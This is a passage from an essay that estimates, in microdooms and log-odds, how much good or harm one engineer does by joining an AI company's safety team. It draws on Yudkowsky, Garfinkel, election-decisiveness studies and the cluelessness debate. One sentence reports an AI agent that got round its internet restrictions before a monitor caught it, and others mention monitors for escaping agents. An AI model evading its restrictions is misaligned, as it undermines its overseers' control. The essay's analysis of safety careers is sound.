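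She needs a number, and 16 microdooms is a reasonable one to use from here on. It allows for diminishing returns and the present size of the field, and it lies between the results that sceptics and enthusiasts would get. The method based on total effort gives about the same figure for four years of average work, assuming an 80 per cent risk, a 5 per cent return per doubling and Hazem's 15,000 researcher-years. The match is a coincidence, since the two methods use different guesses, but it suggests how much work 16 microdooms might represent.

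Adding a whole person to the field averts 15.8 microdooms. Accepting this job adds only the equivalent of 30 per cent of a person, because the company would probably have hired the runner-up otherwise. It therefore averts about 4.7 microdooms (15.8 × 0.30), raising the chance of success from 20 per cent to about 20.0005 per cent. In the simple version, where failure kills everyone alive, that saves about 38,000 lives in expectation.

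Her friend's claim of 100 microdooms is about 21 times her own estimate. If he forgot to allow for the runner-up, his figure falls to 30, about six times hers. He could still be right, but only if safety work is far more effective than the logarithmic estimate assumes, or she is far better at it than the average newcomer.

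## Small changes when success is unlikely

The engineer's estimate of 4.7 microdooms assumes that the chance of success is 20 per cent before she starts. Many people who would advise her against the job think the chance is nearer 1 per cent, and some think it is far lower. If they are right, the same work might raise the chance of success by a different amount.

A combination lock shows how this can happen. Suppose a thief has time for one guess and learns that the first digit is 3. If the lock has three dials, his chance of opening it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a gain of 0.9 percentage points. If it has ten dials, his chance rises from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion, a gain of less than a ten-millionth of a point. The clue makes him ten times as likely to succeed in both cases, but it is worth far less when his starting chance is tiny.

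### The log-odds rule

People who think safety work behaves like the clue often measure it in log-odds. Odds compare the chance of success with the chance of failure, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The blog post *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that the log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Going from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 50 to 51 per cent adds only 0.04.

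Call a small step on this scale a push. To find out what a push does to the probability, start with how fast L changes as p changes:

dL/dp = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 ÷ (p(1 − p))

Turning this upside down gives the rate at which p changes as L changes. For a small push, then:

change in probability ≈ p(1 − p) × push

The friend claimed that the engineer would raise the chance of success from 20 to 20.01 per cent, a change of 0.0001. At 20 per cent, p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, so the push is 0.0001 ÷ 0.16 = 0.000625. The same push adds about 0.0006 percentage points if the chance starts at 1 per cent (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.000625), and about 0.016 points if it starts at 50 per cent.

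The next table applies the rule to the friend's figure and to the engineer's own, whose push is about 0.00003.

| Chance of success before she starts | Friend's claim (percentage points) | Engineer's estimate (microdooms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00006 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 0.0006 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.003 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.016 | 7.3 |
| 75% | 0.012 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0.0006 | 0.3 |

Two advisers could agree on how good the engineer is, what the company would do with her work and how much it would help, and still disagree about the job. If one puts the chance of success at 20 per cent and the other at 1 per cent, the first will credit her with 16 times as much impact. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists about joining a company is mainly about how much danger humanity is in, rather than about the company. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that things will turn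 out well should value the job as little as someone who is 99 per cent sure that they won't.

Pessimism alone is still a weaker reason to refuse the job than it seems. With a 1 per cent starting chance of success, the job saves about 2,300 lives in expectation. A low starting chance also shrinks the effect of every other safety project that acts on the same odds, so it gives no reason to prefer one safety job to another. It matters when the engineer compares safety work with something else, such as paying for malaria nets. People who oppose these jobs but favour other safety work therefore need a further argument, for example that a company hire improves the odds less than an independent researcher does.

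### Yudkowsky's success curve

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the pessimists' case in a 2017 MIRI dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. The company's founder plans to think about security later. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because she thinks raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would help a lot of people.

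Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. She puts the odds against the project at 1,000,000 to 1. With great tact, she might make success five times as likely and bring the odds down to 200,000 to 1, but both chances round to 0.0 per cent. A project with a 15 per cent chance would be worth trying to improve. The curve in the title plots the probability of success against log-odds. It is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, and by Coral's estimate the drone company is far out on the low end.

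Coral is right that the starting point matters enormously. Multiplying the odds by five would raise a project's chance of success from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent, whereas in her example it adds only 4 in a million, which she rounds to no change, from 0.0 to 0.0. That gain is negligible for a drone company, but if the same figures described humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI, it would equal 4 microdooms, or 32,000 expected lives, which is close to the engineer's own estimate.

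Coral also doubts that one adviser can do much for a project like this. An adviser who has to win an argument for every safer design will run out of political capital. Coral would want three experienced security people with real authority, one of them a co-founder. On that view, a junior recruit to a careless company joins a project that is already unlikely to succeed and can improve its chances only slightly.

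Yudkowsky applied the idea to humanity in a post of 1 April 2022, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The title was a joke, but he meant most of the rest. A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes him as writing that doubling humanity's chances "will only take them from 0% to 0%". He suggested that people discouraged by this try to improve the log-odds of survival instead. Each doubling of a very small chance then counts as one unit of progress.

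Readers disagreed about what Yudkowsky meant by 0 per cent, and the difference matters greatly to anyone choosing a career. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the engineer's contribution is worth about 240 lives. If it is one in a billion, the contribution is worth about a 1 in 4,000 chance of saving one life. A colleague at MIRI wrote that he would be astonished if Yudkowsky's estimate were that low.

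### How efforts combine

Nobody has shown that efforts to make AI safe follow a logistic curve. They would if research had to reach a fixed standard, each piece of work raised the research's expected quality by the same amount, and the uncertainty about its final quality had a particular bell-like shape. On those assumptions, a piece of work adds about one-sixteenth as much to the chance of success when that chance is 1 per cent as when it is 20 per cent. With an ordinary bell curve, the fraction is about a tenth. With a Cauchy distribution, which allows for much bigger surprises, it is about 1 in 350, because a project with a 1 per cent chance must then be much further from the standard.

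The value of a new research programme also depends on whether humanity needs one success or many. If any one of several independent programmes could solve the whole problem, a new one makes a difference only if all the others fail. Its value is therefore proportional to the chance that they all fail, and is highest when success is least likely. Work that averts 4.7 microdooms when the existing chance of success is 20 per cent would avert 5.8 if that chance were 1 per cent.

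Now suppose several things must all go right. Making one of them slightly more likely raises the overall chance of success by the same proportion, so when that chance is small, the increase is small too. If the chance starts at 1 per cent, the same work would avert only about 0.24 microdooms. The logistic curve behaves like this case when success is unlikely, and like the case of rival programmes when success is likely.

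Coral's argument suits computer security because an attacker needs only one hole, so the defender has to get everything right. The engineer's test for hidden abilities also depends on several things going right, and some of them are up to her managers and rival companies. For a job like hers, the pessimists are probably right that a low starting chance makes the work less valuable. The argument is much weaker against someone with a new approach that could succeed where everybody else's fails.

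### Log-odds are a poor goal

Measuring work in log-odds can help people with very different expectations talk to each other. One reader of the 2022 post, who put the risk of disaster at 20 per cent, imagined a spectacular research success that cut his estimate to 10 per cent, and guessed that it might move Yudkowsky from 99 per cent to 98. The first change is ten times the second in percentage points, but they are similar in log-odds, at 0.81 and 0.70, so by that measure both men would think the research about equally good.

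If the starting chance and each project's effect are known, ranking projects by log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The two orders can differ when a project is a gamble. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5 per cent chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give a 0.1 or a 1 per cent chance. The gamble is better because its average chance is 0.55 per cent. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32 per cent, so someone maximising average log-odds would turn it down. Humanity's chance of survival would then be 0.05 percentage points lower, a loss of 500 microdooms or 4 million expected lives.

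The same person would sometimes prefer not to learn how bad things are. Before she finds out how the gamble turned out, her score is the log-odds of a 0.55 per cent chance. Once she finds out, her score will on average be only the log-odds of a 0.32 per cent chance, though finding out has made nobody less safe. She wants people to survive, so she should maximise the probability that they do, even though thinking in log-odds may keep up a pessimist's morale.

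A pessimist who does so has to take seriously the possibility that she is wrong. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that humanity's chance of survival is one in a million, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is really 50 per cent. The engineer's push averts 0.00003 microdooms in the first case and 7.3 in the second. A 1 per cent chance of averting 7.3 microdooms is worth about 0.07, so nearly all the job's expected value comes from the case she thinks is unlikely.

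### Assured, hopeless and close worlds

Garfinkel, in *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, divides the possibilities in a similar way. In what he calls bumper scenarios, humanity avoids catastrophe whatever safety researchers do. In waterfall scenarios, it is doomed whatever they do. In tightrope scenarios, good work could change the outcome. Which scenario we are in depends on how much protection advanced AI turns out to need. Weak rules and a few decent tests might be enough, or even the strongest measures that governments and companies would plausibly accept might be too weak.

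An average chance of 20 per cent can come from very different mixtures of assured, hopeless and close worlds. In the table below, the chance of success is 99.99 per cent in assured worlds, 0.01 per cent in hopeless ones and 50 per cent in close ones. The engineer gives the same push in all of them.

| Assured | Close | Hopeless | Average chance of success | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
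| 19% | 2% | 79% | 20% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 20% | 2.9 |

In the first row, about 98 per cent of her impact comes from close worlds, although she has only a 2 per cent chance of living in one. In the other rows the share is above 99 per cent. If she instead knew that the chance was 20 per cent, rather than an average over different possible worlds, the same push would avert 4.7 microdooms, about 32 times as much as in the first row. For any given average, her effect shrinks as the possible worlds differ more. To work out how useful a colleague ought to think her job is, she would therefore need to ask him both for his "probability of doom" and for how likely he thinks it is that the outcome is still open.

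However, she shouldn't cut her estimate to 0.15 because of this table. Her 4.7 microdooms came from a guess about how many percentage points the whole field could add, and anyone who made that guess carefully would already have allowed for worlds in which research is useless. She can use the table to check her guess. If only 2 per cent of worlds are close, averting 4.7 microdooms on average means averting about 235 in each close world, which is a lot for one recruit, but she needs to avert only about 12 in each if 40 per cent are close.

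### Planning for a world you may not be in

Garfinkel concludes that people who work on catastrophic risk should mostly "condition" on being in a tightrope scenario, which means choosing what to do as if the outcome were open. The engineer can use this advice to choose projects within her job even if she doesn't believe the outcome is open. She might start with a monitor that catches an escaping agent within minutes, because it would help wherever such an agent can still be stopped. A safeguard that would matter only if every government banned the technology could come later.

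When she decides whether the job is worth taking at all, she can no longer ignore how unlikely close worlds are. If she has a 2 per cent chance of being in one and values the job as though she were certain to be, she overstates its value fiftyfold.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares this attitude to that of a losing card player. He knows he will probably lose, but he works out which cards could still save him and plays so that he will win if he draws one. The post describes this as more motivating than dying with dignity, though it acknowledges Yudkowsky's point that people in desperate situations tend to deceive themselves.

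Researchers often add one convenient assumption to another. A researcher might assume that her managers will listen, that the danger will become apparent early and that rival companies will copy her safeguard. If each assumption has an independent 30 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3 per cent. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that you can make such an assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea. The post's answer is that some unlikely things are necessary, and that it is reasonable to work on one of them while others work on the rest. That seems right, provided the researcher multiplies her own chance of success by the chance that the rest will succeed.

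Card players can count the cards that would save them. Several commenters objected that nobody has a similar list of what would make AI go well, and that someone who wrongly believes her plan is the only hope may wreck other people's better plans.

### What one vote is worth

When success and failure are closely balanced, a very small difference may decide the outcome. Most researchers will then have no effect on whether the effort succeeds, but perhaps one of them will decide it. Voters in a close election are in the same position, and statisticians have calculated the chance that a single vote decides the result.

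In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated the probability that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. A vote is decisive only if the voter's state is necessary for victory and the vote in that state is tied. They estimated the probability of each condition from state polls a week before the election and multiplied the two. pakremp, who later repeated the calculation with newer forecasts, described a state as necessary when neither candidate has 270 electoral votes without it.

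Suppose the forecasts for a state leave 200,000 equally likely final margins, one of which is a tie, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that the election depends on that state. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a voter there a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election. Gelman and colleagues found roughly that chance for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and an average of 1 in 60 million for the whole country.

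The Honolulu Advertiser reported more exact odds of 1 in 6.1 million for New Mexico and 1 in 7.9 million for Virginia, and explained that the odds depend on how close the race is, not on how big the state is. A voter in a safe state is like a researcher in a world where success is already assured or hopeless. Her vote is counted like anyone else's, but the result is almost certain without it.

A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding an election can still be worth casting. Suppose the better candidate's victory would be worth $100 to each of 300 million Americans, or $30 billion in total. One sixty-millionth of that is $500, a good return on an hour at a polling station. In a state where the chance is 1 in 10 million, the vote is worth $3,000. Almost all of this benefit goes to other people, so a voter who cares only about his own $100 has little reason to be persuaded.

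In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore an effect merely because it is very unlikely. He thought we can usually neglect tiny chances, but not when an act could affect a very large number of people or when people will run the same small risk a very large number of times.

He asks us to imagine nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. Each reactor component might have a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days, even though each decision to ignore a component would look sensible on its own.

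Parfit's point about large numbers of people helps the engineer more than his reactor example does. The reactors run day after day, so the small risks add up to near-certain disaster, while the world will develop advanced AI only once. Safety researchers can say that many of them face the same choice, and that the field would disappear if they all neglected their small chances. But the engineer is deciding only for herself, so for her the argument depends mostly on how many people could die.

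### Where the comparison with research fails

The engineer's 4.7 microdooms amount to about a 1 in 213,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That makes her about 280 times as likely to be decisive as the average American voter in 2008, but the job takes far more time than voting. If she works 2,000 hours a year for four years, each hour has about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of being decisive, so an hour spent voting is about 28 times as likely to be decisive as an hour of her work. The comparison favours her work only because she thinks far more is at stake.

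The voter's probability also rests on much better evidence than the researcher's. Gelman and colleagues had polls from every state and could use the results of many earlier elections to judge how wrong polls tend to be. Safety researchers have no comparable data for estimating their own chance of making a difference.

Research may not have the sharp threshold that elections have, where a candidate who loses by one vote gets nothing. A safeguard that narrowly fails to prevent one accident may still delay it or make the next one less severe, so a researcher can do some good without being decisive.

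Finally, every vote adds exactly one to a candidate's total, whereas a researcher's contribution can be worth a thousand times a colleague's, or nothing. Her work can also do harm if it helps the company build a dangerous system sooner.

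## Whether the hire could make things worse

The engineer has assumed that taking the job can only help. Many opponents of these jobs think it would probably do harm, though they don't expect the company to make her build more powerful models against her will. They think most company safety work either helps the company keep building or gives it an excuse to, and leaves the hardest problems unsolved. One person's share of that harm would be small, but so is the benefit she hopes for, and she has to multiply both by the same 8 billion lives.

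### Making a dangerous product easier to sell

"Capability" can mean what an AI system is able to do, or how reliably people can get it to do what they want. Safety research often improves this reliability, even when it doesn't change what the system is able to do. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. If safety researchers fix that fault, the manufacturer can sell the robot and spend the money on developing a more powerful one.

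Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the answers people prefer. It made language models much more useful, and some people in the field conclude that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell. Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result, and AI companies had an obvious motive to find such a method themselves.

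Safety work can also lead managers to release a dangerous model they would otherwise have held back. They may count their profits and their own lives but not the full loss to everyone else, and so accept more risk than the public should. Suppose they will release a model if its chance of causing a catastrophe is 5 per cent or less. A new model has a 20 per cent chance, so they hold it back. Safety researchers cut the figure to 4 per cent, and the managers release it. The model is now five times safer, but its release has raised the danger to the world from nothing to 4 per cent. If the managers would have released it anyway, the same work would have lowered the danger by 16 percentage points.

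The staff refining GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September 2026, could make things better or worse. If they fix the faults that testers noticed but miss a deeper one, OpenAI may release the model sooner with that fault still in it.

The engineer's replaceability reduces this kind of harm as well as the good she does. Companies will pay somebody to do safety work that makes money, so she changes little by doing it herself. Theoretical research has fewer commercial uses, so it is less likely to speed up development. But somebody else is also less likely to do it, so it would do more damage if it supplied the one missing step that made a dangerous system profitable.

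### Reassuring people who ought to worry

A company can point to its safety staff when legislators propose stricter rules or when it recruits idealistic engineers. A critic once complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board described posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, including IT support and product engineering, as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems. The charity removed one listing and left most of the others. A reputation for safety can evidently help advertise jobs that have little to do with safety, but we can't tell from this whether the companies built anything sooner.

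The engineer's name would add a little to that reputation, especially if people outside the company respect her. She can limit the effect by being open about her doubts. For example, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025 wrote in the essay announcing the move that no company had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and put the chance of such AI destroying humanity's future in double digits.

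She could also mislead people by exaggerating her results. If a weak paper attracts attention, managers may think a problem is nearly solved, and other researchers may take up work that leads nowhere.

One critic would rather companies admit that they are being reckless than hire people into almost ceremonial safety posts. But a company without safety staff might carry on and admit nothing. Defenders of these jobs add that engineers who build models will take the danger more seriously if they eat lunch every day with someone who is worried about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so an employee at one of these companies can point to her own chief executive's signature when she raises the subject.

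### Drawing people away from independent work

Anthropic employed nearly a third of the safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies, and about 7 per cent of the technical researchers in the September 2025 tally of the whole field. When one company employs many of a field's researchers, others may hesitate to criticise it because their friends work there or they might apply for a job there. Researchers who spend all day together may also start to make the same mistakes. If the company changes course, as OpenAI did when it dissolved its long-term safety team, it disrupts a large part of the field at once.

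A company can also forbid its staff from sharing what they discover, so a safety method that the engineer would have published at a university might help only that company.

Concentration has advantages too, since researchers learn from colleagues who work on similar problems. The engineer should also avoid counting the same loss twice. She will subtract the work she would have done elsewhere when she compares this job with her alternatives, so she should count only the effect on other people's work here.

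### Changing the researcher's own judgement

An employee who owns shares in an AI company loses money if the company gives up a profitable model for the sake of safety. One Anthropic employee with shares wrote that this hardly affects his decisions, and that he worries more about pressures such as his social circle and the security and status of his job. Another person replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both could be right, but nearly all the evidence is what employees say about themselves, which is unreliable if they are biased.

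The engineer could refuse shares, which would remove one source of bias and make her more credible to outsiders. But it might also make her less persuasive inside the company, because colleagues may listen more readily to someone who would lose as much as they would from a delay.

Opponents also suspect that people at these companies believe ordinary machine-learning methods will make AI safe because that belief lets them hold prestigious, well-paid jobs with a clear conscience. A defender answered that one could be just as cynical about theorists at non-profits, who avoid a fiercely competitive field. Neither suspicion helps the engineer judge whether the belief is true. Besides writing down her views before she starts, she would do well to stay in touch with people who disagree with her.

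### Postponing failure until it is worse

The harms discussed so far come from safety work that people misuse or do badly. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) that safety measures could also cause harm by succeeding.

They imagine a climber four feet up a cliff who asks for chalk to improve her grip. You are certain that she will fall before she reaches the top. With the chalk, she will fall from higher up, so you should refuse and let her break a few bones now. Their argument about AI has four premises:

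1. AI will cause a serious failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't count against sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

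Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control is very hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. AI might help make itself safe, but even if its ability to protect grew as fast as its ability to harm, chance fluctuations would still create dangerous moments.

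People who favour mitigation hope to make the fall less damaging. Cappelen and colleagues think mitigation faces the same limits, and that nobody can undo a death. But they concede that handles fixed to the cliff could prevent or slow falls, and that climbing with handles might be a good idea.

The third reply is that later failures also matter, partly because people learn from failures. The philosophers answer that if it is right to refuse chalk on one climb, it is right on every climb. This seems too hasty, because refusing the chalk saves the climber only if a small fall makes her give up or climb more carefully. If she tries again the same way, she may still fall from the top.

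Suppose an early AI failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill everybody. Without safety work, the early failure happens and has a 10 per cent chance of frightening people into stopping AI development for good. Safety work would prevent the early failure and have some chance of preventing the later one. It is then worth doing if that chance is more than about 10 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the two sides need to argue about whether an early disaster is more likely to stop development than safety work is to prevent a late one.

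People can also learn from accidents that kill nobody. When OpenAI's monitor caught the agent that had got round its internet restrictions, safety work exposed a small failure that had done little harm.

A reader of *AI Safety* objected that many safety advocates mainly want to halt development, which would keep the climber near the ground. Some of the engineer's projects could have a similar effect, such as a test that persuades managers to hold a model back. A filter that makes a flawed model fit to sell is more like chalk, because it helps the climber go higher.

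### Strengthening whatever the company already does

The philosopher who joined Anthropic accepts a general argument against jobs like his. By default, an employee should expect to push the institution further in whatever direction it is already going. If a company is making the world more dangerous, another capable recruit will on average help it do so.

How much this matters to the engineer depends on how harmful the company is. Suppose it has 5,000 employees and she strengthens it as much as the average one does. Before allowing for the runner-up, her safety work averts 15.8 microdooms. Her support for the company would cancel that if the company raised the risk of catastrophe by about 8 percentage points, which is 5,000 times as much. Allowing for the runner-up doesn't change that figure if the same 30 per cent factor applies to both her safety work and her support for the company. Someone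 who thinks the company adds only 1 point of risk should therefore worry much less than someone who thinks it adds 20.

The philosopher replies that a particular role can have a different effect from the institution as a whole. AI companies are well placed to study the most advanced models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour, and set testing standards that other firms copy. Such work can even help governments restrain the industry. He says people have to judge each role separately and correct for wanting their own to be an exception.

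He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without it, but the comparison is difficult because he also has to imagine what its employees would be doing instead. His case does not depend on Anthropic being good overall, since he knows people whose work seems good at organisations he considers more likely to be harmful. He is wary of any argument for a job that relies on the company crippling its own business for the sake of safety.

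Some people would refuse the job even if they expected to do good there, because they think it wrong to join an enterprise that endangers everyone. His intuition is that at least some safety researchers may rightly join, but he does not claim to have settled the question.

### How much harm would cancel the benefit

A sceptic in an online debate about these jobs asked how much a hire could damage outside research before she undid the good she did at the company. Suppose advanced AI goes well if either the company or outside researchers solve the safety problem. The company's chance of doing so is p, the outsiders' chance is s, and the two are independent. Disaster requires both to fail, so:

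chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

An increase in p, written Δp, helps only if the outsiders fail, so it adds Δp(1 − s) to the chance of success. A loss in s hurts only if the company fails, so it subtracts that loss multiplied by (1 − p). The two cancel when:

loss in s = Δp(1 − s) ÷ (1 − p)

The sceptic supposed that outsiders would have an 80 per cent chance if they had enough time. If p is 20 per cent and the engineer raises it by 0.01 of a percentage point, a loss of 0.0025 of a percentage point in s cancels the gain (0.01 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8). She could cause that loss by helping the company build its system sooner, which would leave the outsiders less time.

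But the outsiders will run out of time if the company finishes first, and their chance of finishing before it may be nearer 5 per cent. The tolerable loss then rises to about 0.012 points (0.01 × 0.95 ÷ 0.8), nearly five times as much. The 5 per cent figure also fits the running example better, because it makes the overall chance of success 24 per cent. With s at 80 per cent, the overall chance would be 84 per cent, and far fewer people would be alarmed.

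The defender in that debate replied that anyone can invent probabilities that make the job harmful, but realistic ones would not. Neither estimated how much sooner one hire would bring dangerous AI, but a rough estimate is possible. In the earlier example, where 1,100 researchers need ten years to make AI safe, one more saves about 3.3 days, or about one day after applying the 30 per cent replacement factor. The engineer would cancel that gain by bringing dangerous AI forward by a day. If the company's 5,000 employees also need ten years to build that AI, an extra employee of average usefulness brings it forward by about 0.7 days, or 0.2 days after applying the same factor.

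With those illustrative numbers, the good would be about five times the harm, even if she advanced the company's models as much as an ordinary colleague would. The harm would be smaller if a rival was about to build the same thing. But the calculation assumes her safety work is as useful as the average researcher's, and a discovery that every company copied could bring dangerous AI forward by weeks.

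### Putting a chance of harm into the estimate

If the engineer can put a probability on doing harm, she can include it directly. Let h be the chance that her work helps, and k the size of the harm as a multiple of the benefit. The share of the original benefit that remains is:

h − k(1 − h)

With a 90 per cent chance of helping and a 10 per cent chance of doing equal harm, 80 per cent of the benefit remains. Her 4.7 microdooms become 3.8. Other assumptions change the result more:

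| Chance of helping | Size of harm compared with benefit | Share of benefit left | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Equal | 80% | 3.8 |
| 90% | Three times | 60% | 2.8 |
| 70% | Three-tenths | 61% | 2.9 |
| 50% | Equal | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | Twice | −20% | −0.9 |

She should make this correction only if her first estimate left out harm. Someone who guesses that an ideal workforce would lower the risk by 20 points may already have allowed for projects that backfire. In the running example, her guess counted only benefits, so her figure is now 3.8.

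The third row of the table uses default values from a cost-effectiveness model that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released in 2023. People who looked up the defaults for a very large AI safety project found that they were set to a 97.3 per cent chance of no effect. If there was an effect, it had a 70 per cent chance of being good and a 30 per cent chance of being bad, and a bad effect would be three-tenths as large as a good one. That gives a 1.9 per cent chance of helping and a 0.8 per cent chance of doing harm.

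Rethink Priorities meant users to replace these numbers with their own. The model uses the same split between good and bad effects for a small AI project, with a 96.4 per cent chance of no effect. A commenter on *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* expected the large project to have higher chances of both success and backfiring.

Small changes to such a model can reverse its answer. When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the average result swung between positive and negative even with 150,000 simulations, and it took billions of simulations to settle. The organisation also warned that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value could be massively negative. One user reported that almost all the results for AI projects were negative under the risk-averse weightings.

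A reader of the career calculator discussed earlier noticed that it left out harm. Its maker suggested a 90 to 10 split to fix this. The reader thought the numbers mattered less than a theory of why some past safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. This is sensible advice for choosing projects, but the engineer still needs some estimate of the harm to decide about the job.

### When nobody can say whether the effect is good

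The engineer needs some basis for choosing a figure such as 90 per cent. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when people cannot tell whether an action's total consequences are good or bad. Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple form from a complex one. In a simple case, holding a door open for a stranger may change whom he meets and which children are born, but we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so we can ignore them. In complex cases, we have serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The engineer's job looks like a complex case, since her work might prevent a disaster or help a company towards one.

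DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people weighing large-scale actions have not thought of many of the possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. "AI causes a catastrophe", for example, covers a huge range of events. Any exact value for such an outcome is arbitrary, so he would give the job a range of expected values, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. If accepting looks better on some of these and declining on others, he thinks an impartial altruist has no justification for preferring either.

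If the job's value ranges from −6 to 5 microdooms, adding 0.1 microdooms moves the range to between −5.9 and 5.1, and she still can't say whether accepting is better. This differs from an exact tie between accepting and declining, where the extra 0.1 would make accepting better. She can't use the midpoint either, because nothing in her evidence makes it a better estimate than any other number in the range.

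DiGiovanni (2026) answers the main objections in *Cluelessness*. The philosopher William MacAskill, among others, suggests that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out, since we don't know whether they are good or bad overall. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance is no reason to assume an exact balance, and that discovering one new consequence would upset the balance anyway. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people can weigh outcomes they are only dimly aware of, as they do under ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni replies that ordinary uncertainty at least involves outcomes we can specify.

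Others point out that the engineer has to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees, but says that having to choose doesn't give her an impartial reason to prefer either option. A more practical objection is that people always act on rough models and overlook things, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about everyday decisions. He answers that in everyday life we understand how our actions work or have a record of success. People trying to improve the whole future have neither, he says, and they have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a good plan look bad.

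That answer is persuasive about the distant future but less so about the next few years. The engineer knows a fair amount about how a monitor catches an escaping agent, and if she cares mainly about people alive now, she has fewer unknown consequences to weigh. But even over a few years, whether her work does more good than harm may depend on whether it speeds up a rival. If she has no grounds for judging whether it will, she has no basis for putting her chance of doing good at 90 per cent.

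The argument is still disputed. A contest in August 2026 drew 76 essays in reply (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won first prize, but the three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so their verdict is not independent.

Even if he is right, that gives the engineer no reason to refuse the job, because declining also has unforeseeable consequences. DiGiovanni says that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide her. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) explores another option, which is to set aside the effects she is clueless about and act on the rest. He thinks this would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. In a safety job, it would favour protecting the people who already use the company's models.

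## Whether a tiny probability is reason enough to act

After allowing for possible harm, the engineer estimates that accepting the job averts 3.8 microdooms, which is roughly a 1 in 260,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Multiplying that chance by the 8 billion people alive gives about 30,000 expected lives saved. The decision would be easy if she could save 30,000 people for certain, but there is a more than 99.999 per cent chance that her choice makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens. She has to decide whether a tiny chance of saving everyone is as good as saving 30,000 people for certain.

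### The case for multiplying

Expected value looks less strange from the point of view of the people at risk. If she takes the job, each of the 8 billion becomes 3.8 in a million less likely to die in the catastrophe. People already pay for small reductions in risk when they buy smoke alarms. If each person would pay one cent for this one, together they would pay $80 million. A cent is a low price, because someone who would pay no more than that values their own life at about $2,600.

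The traditional argument for maximising expected value is that someone who faces the same gamble often enough will almost certainly end up close to its average result. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who thinks we should ignore very small probabilities, objects that we only live once. The engineer can't repeat her career 260,000 times. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that this objection has some force when people choose for their own benefit. But he answers that how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of very many people, and if they all maximise expected value, the rare successes will make up for the failures.

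His answer helps the engineer only if she sees herself as one of many people taking unrelated long shots, like chemists looking for new antibiotics. Safety researchers' luck doesn't average out across the group, because they are all trying to prevent the same catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) is the best-known warning against multiplying tiny chances by huge stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill a vast number of people. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can make the number as large as he likes. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. The stranger threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number that is far larger still but takes only six characters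 to write.

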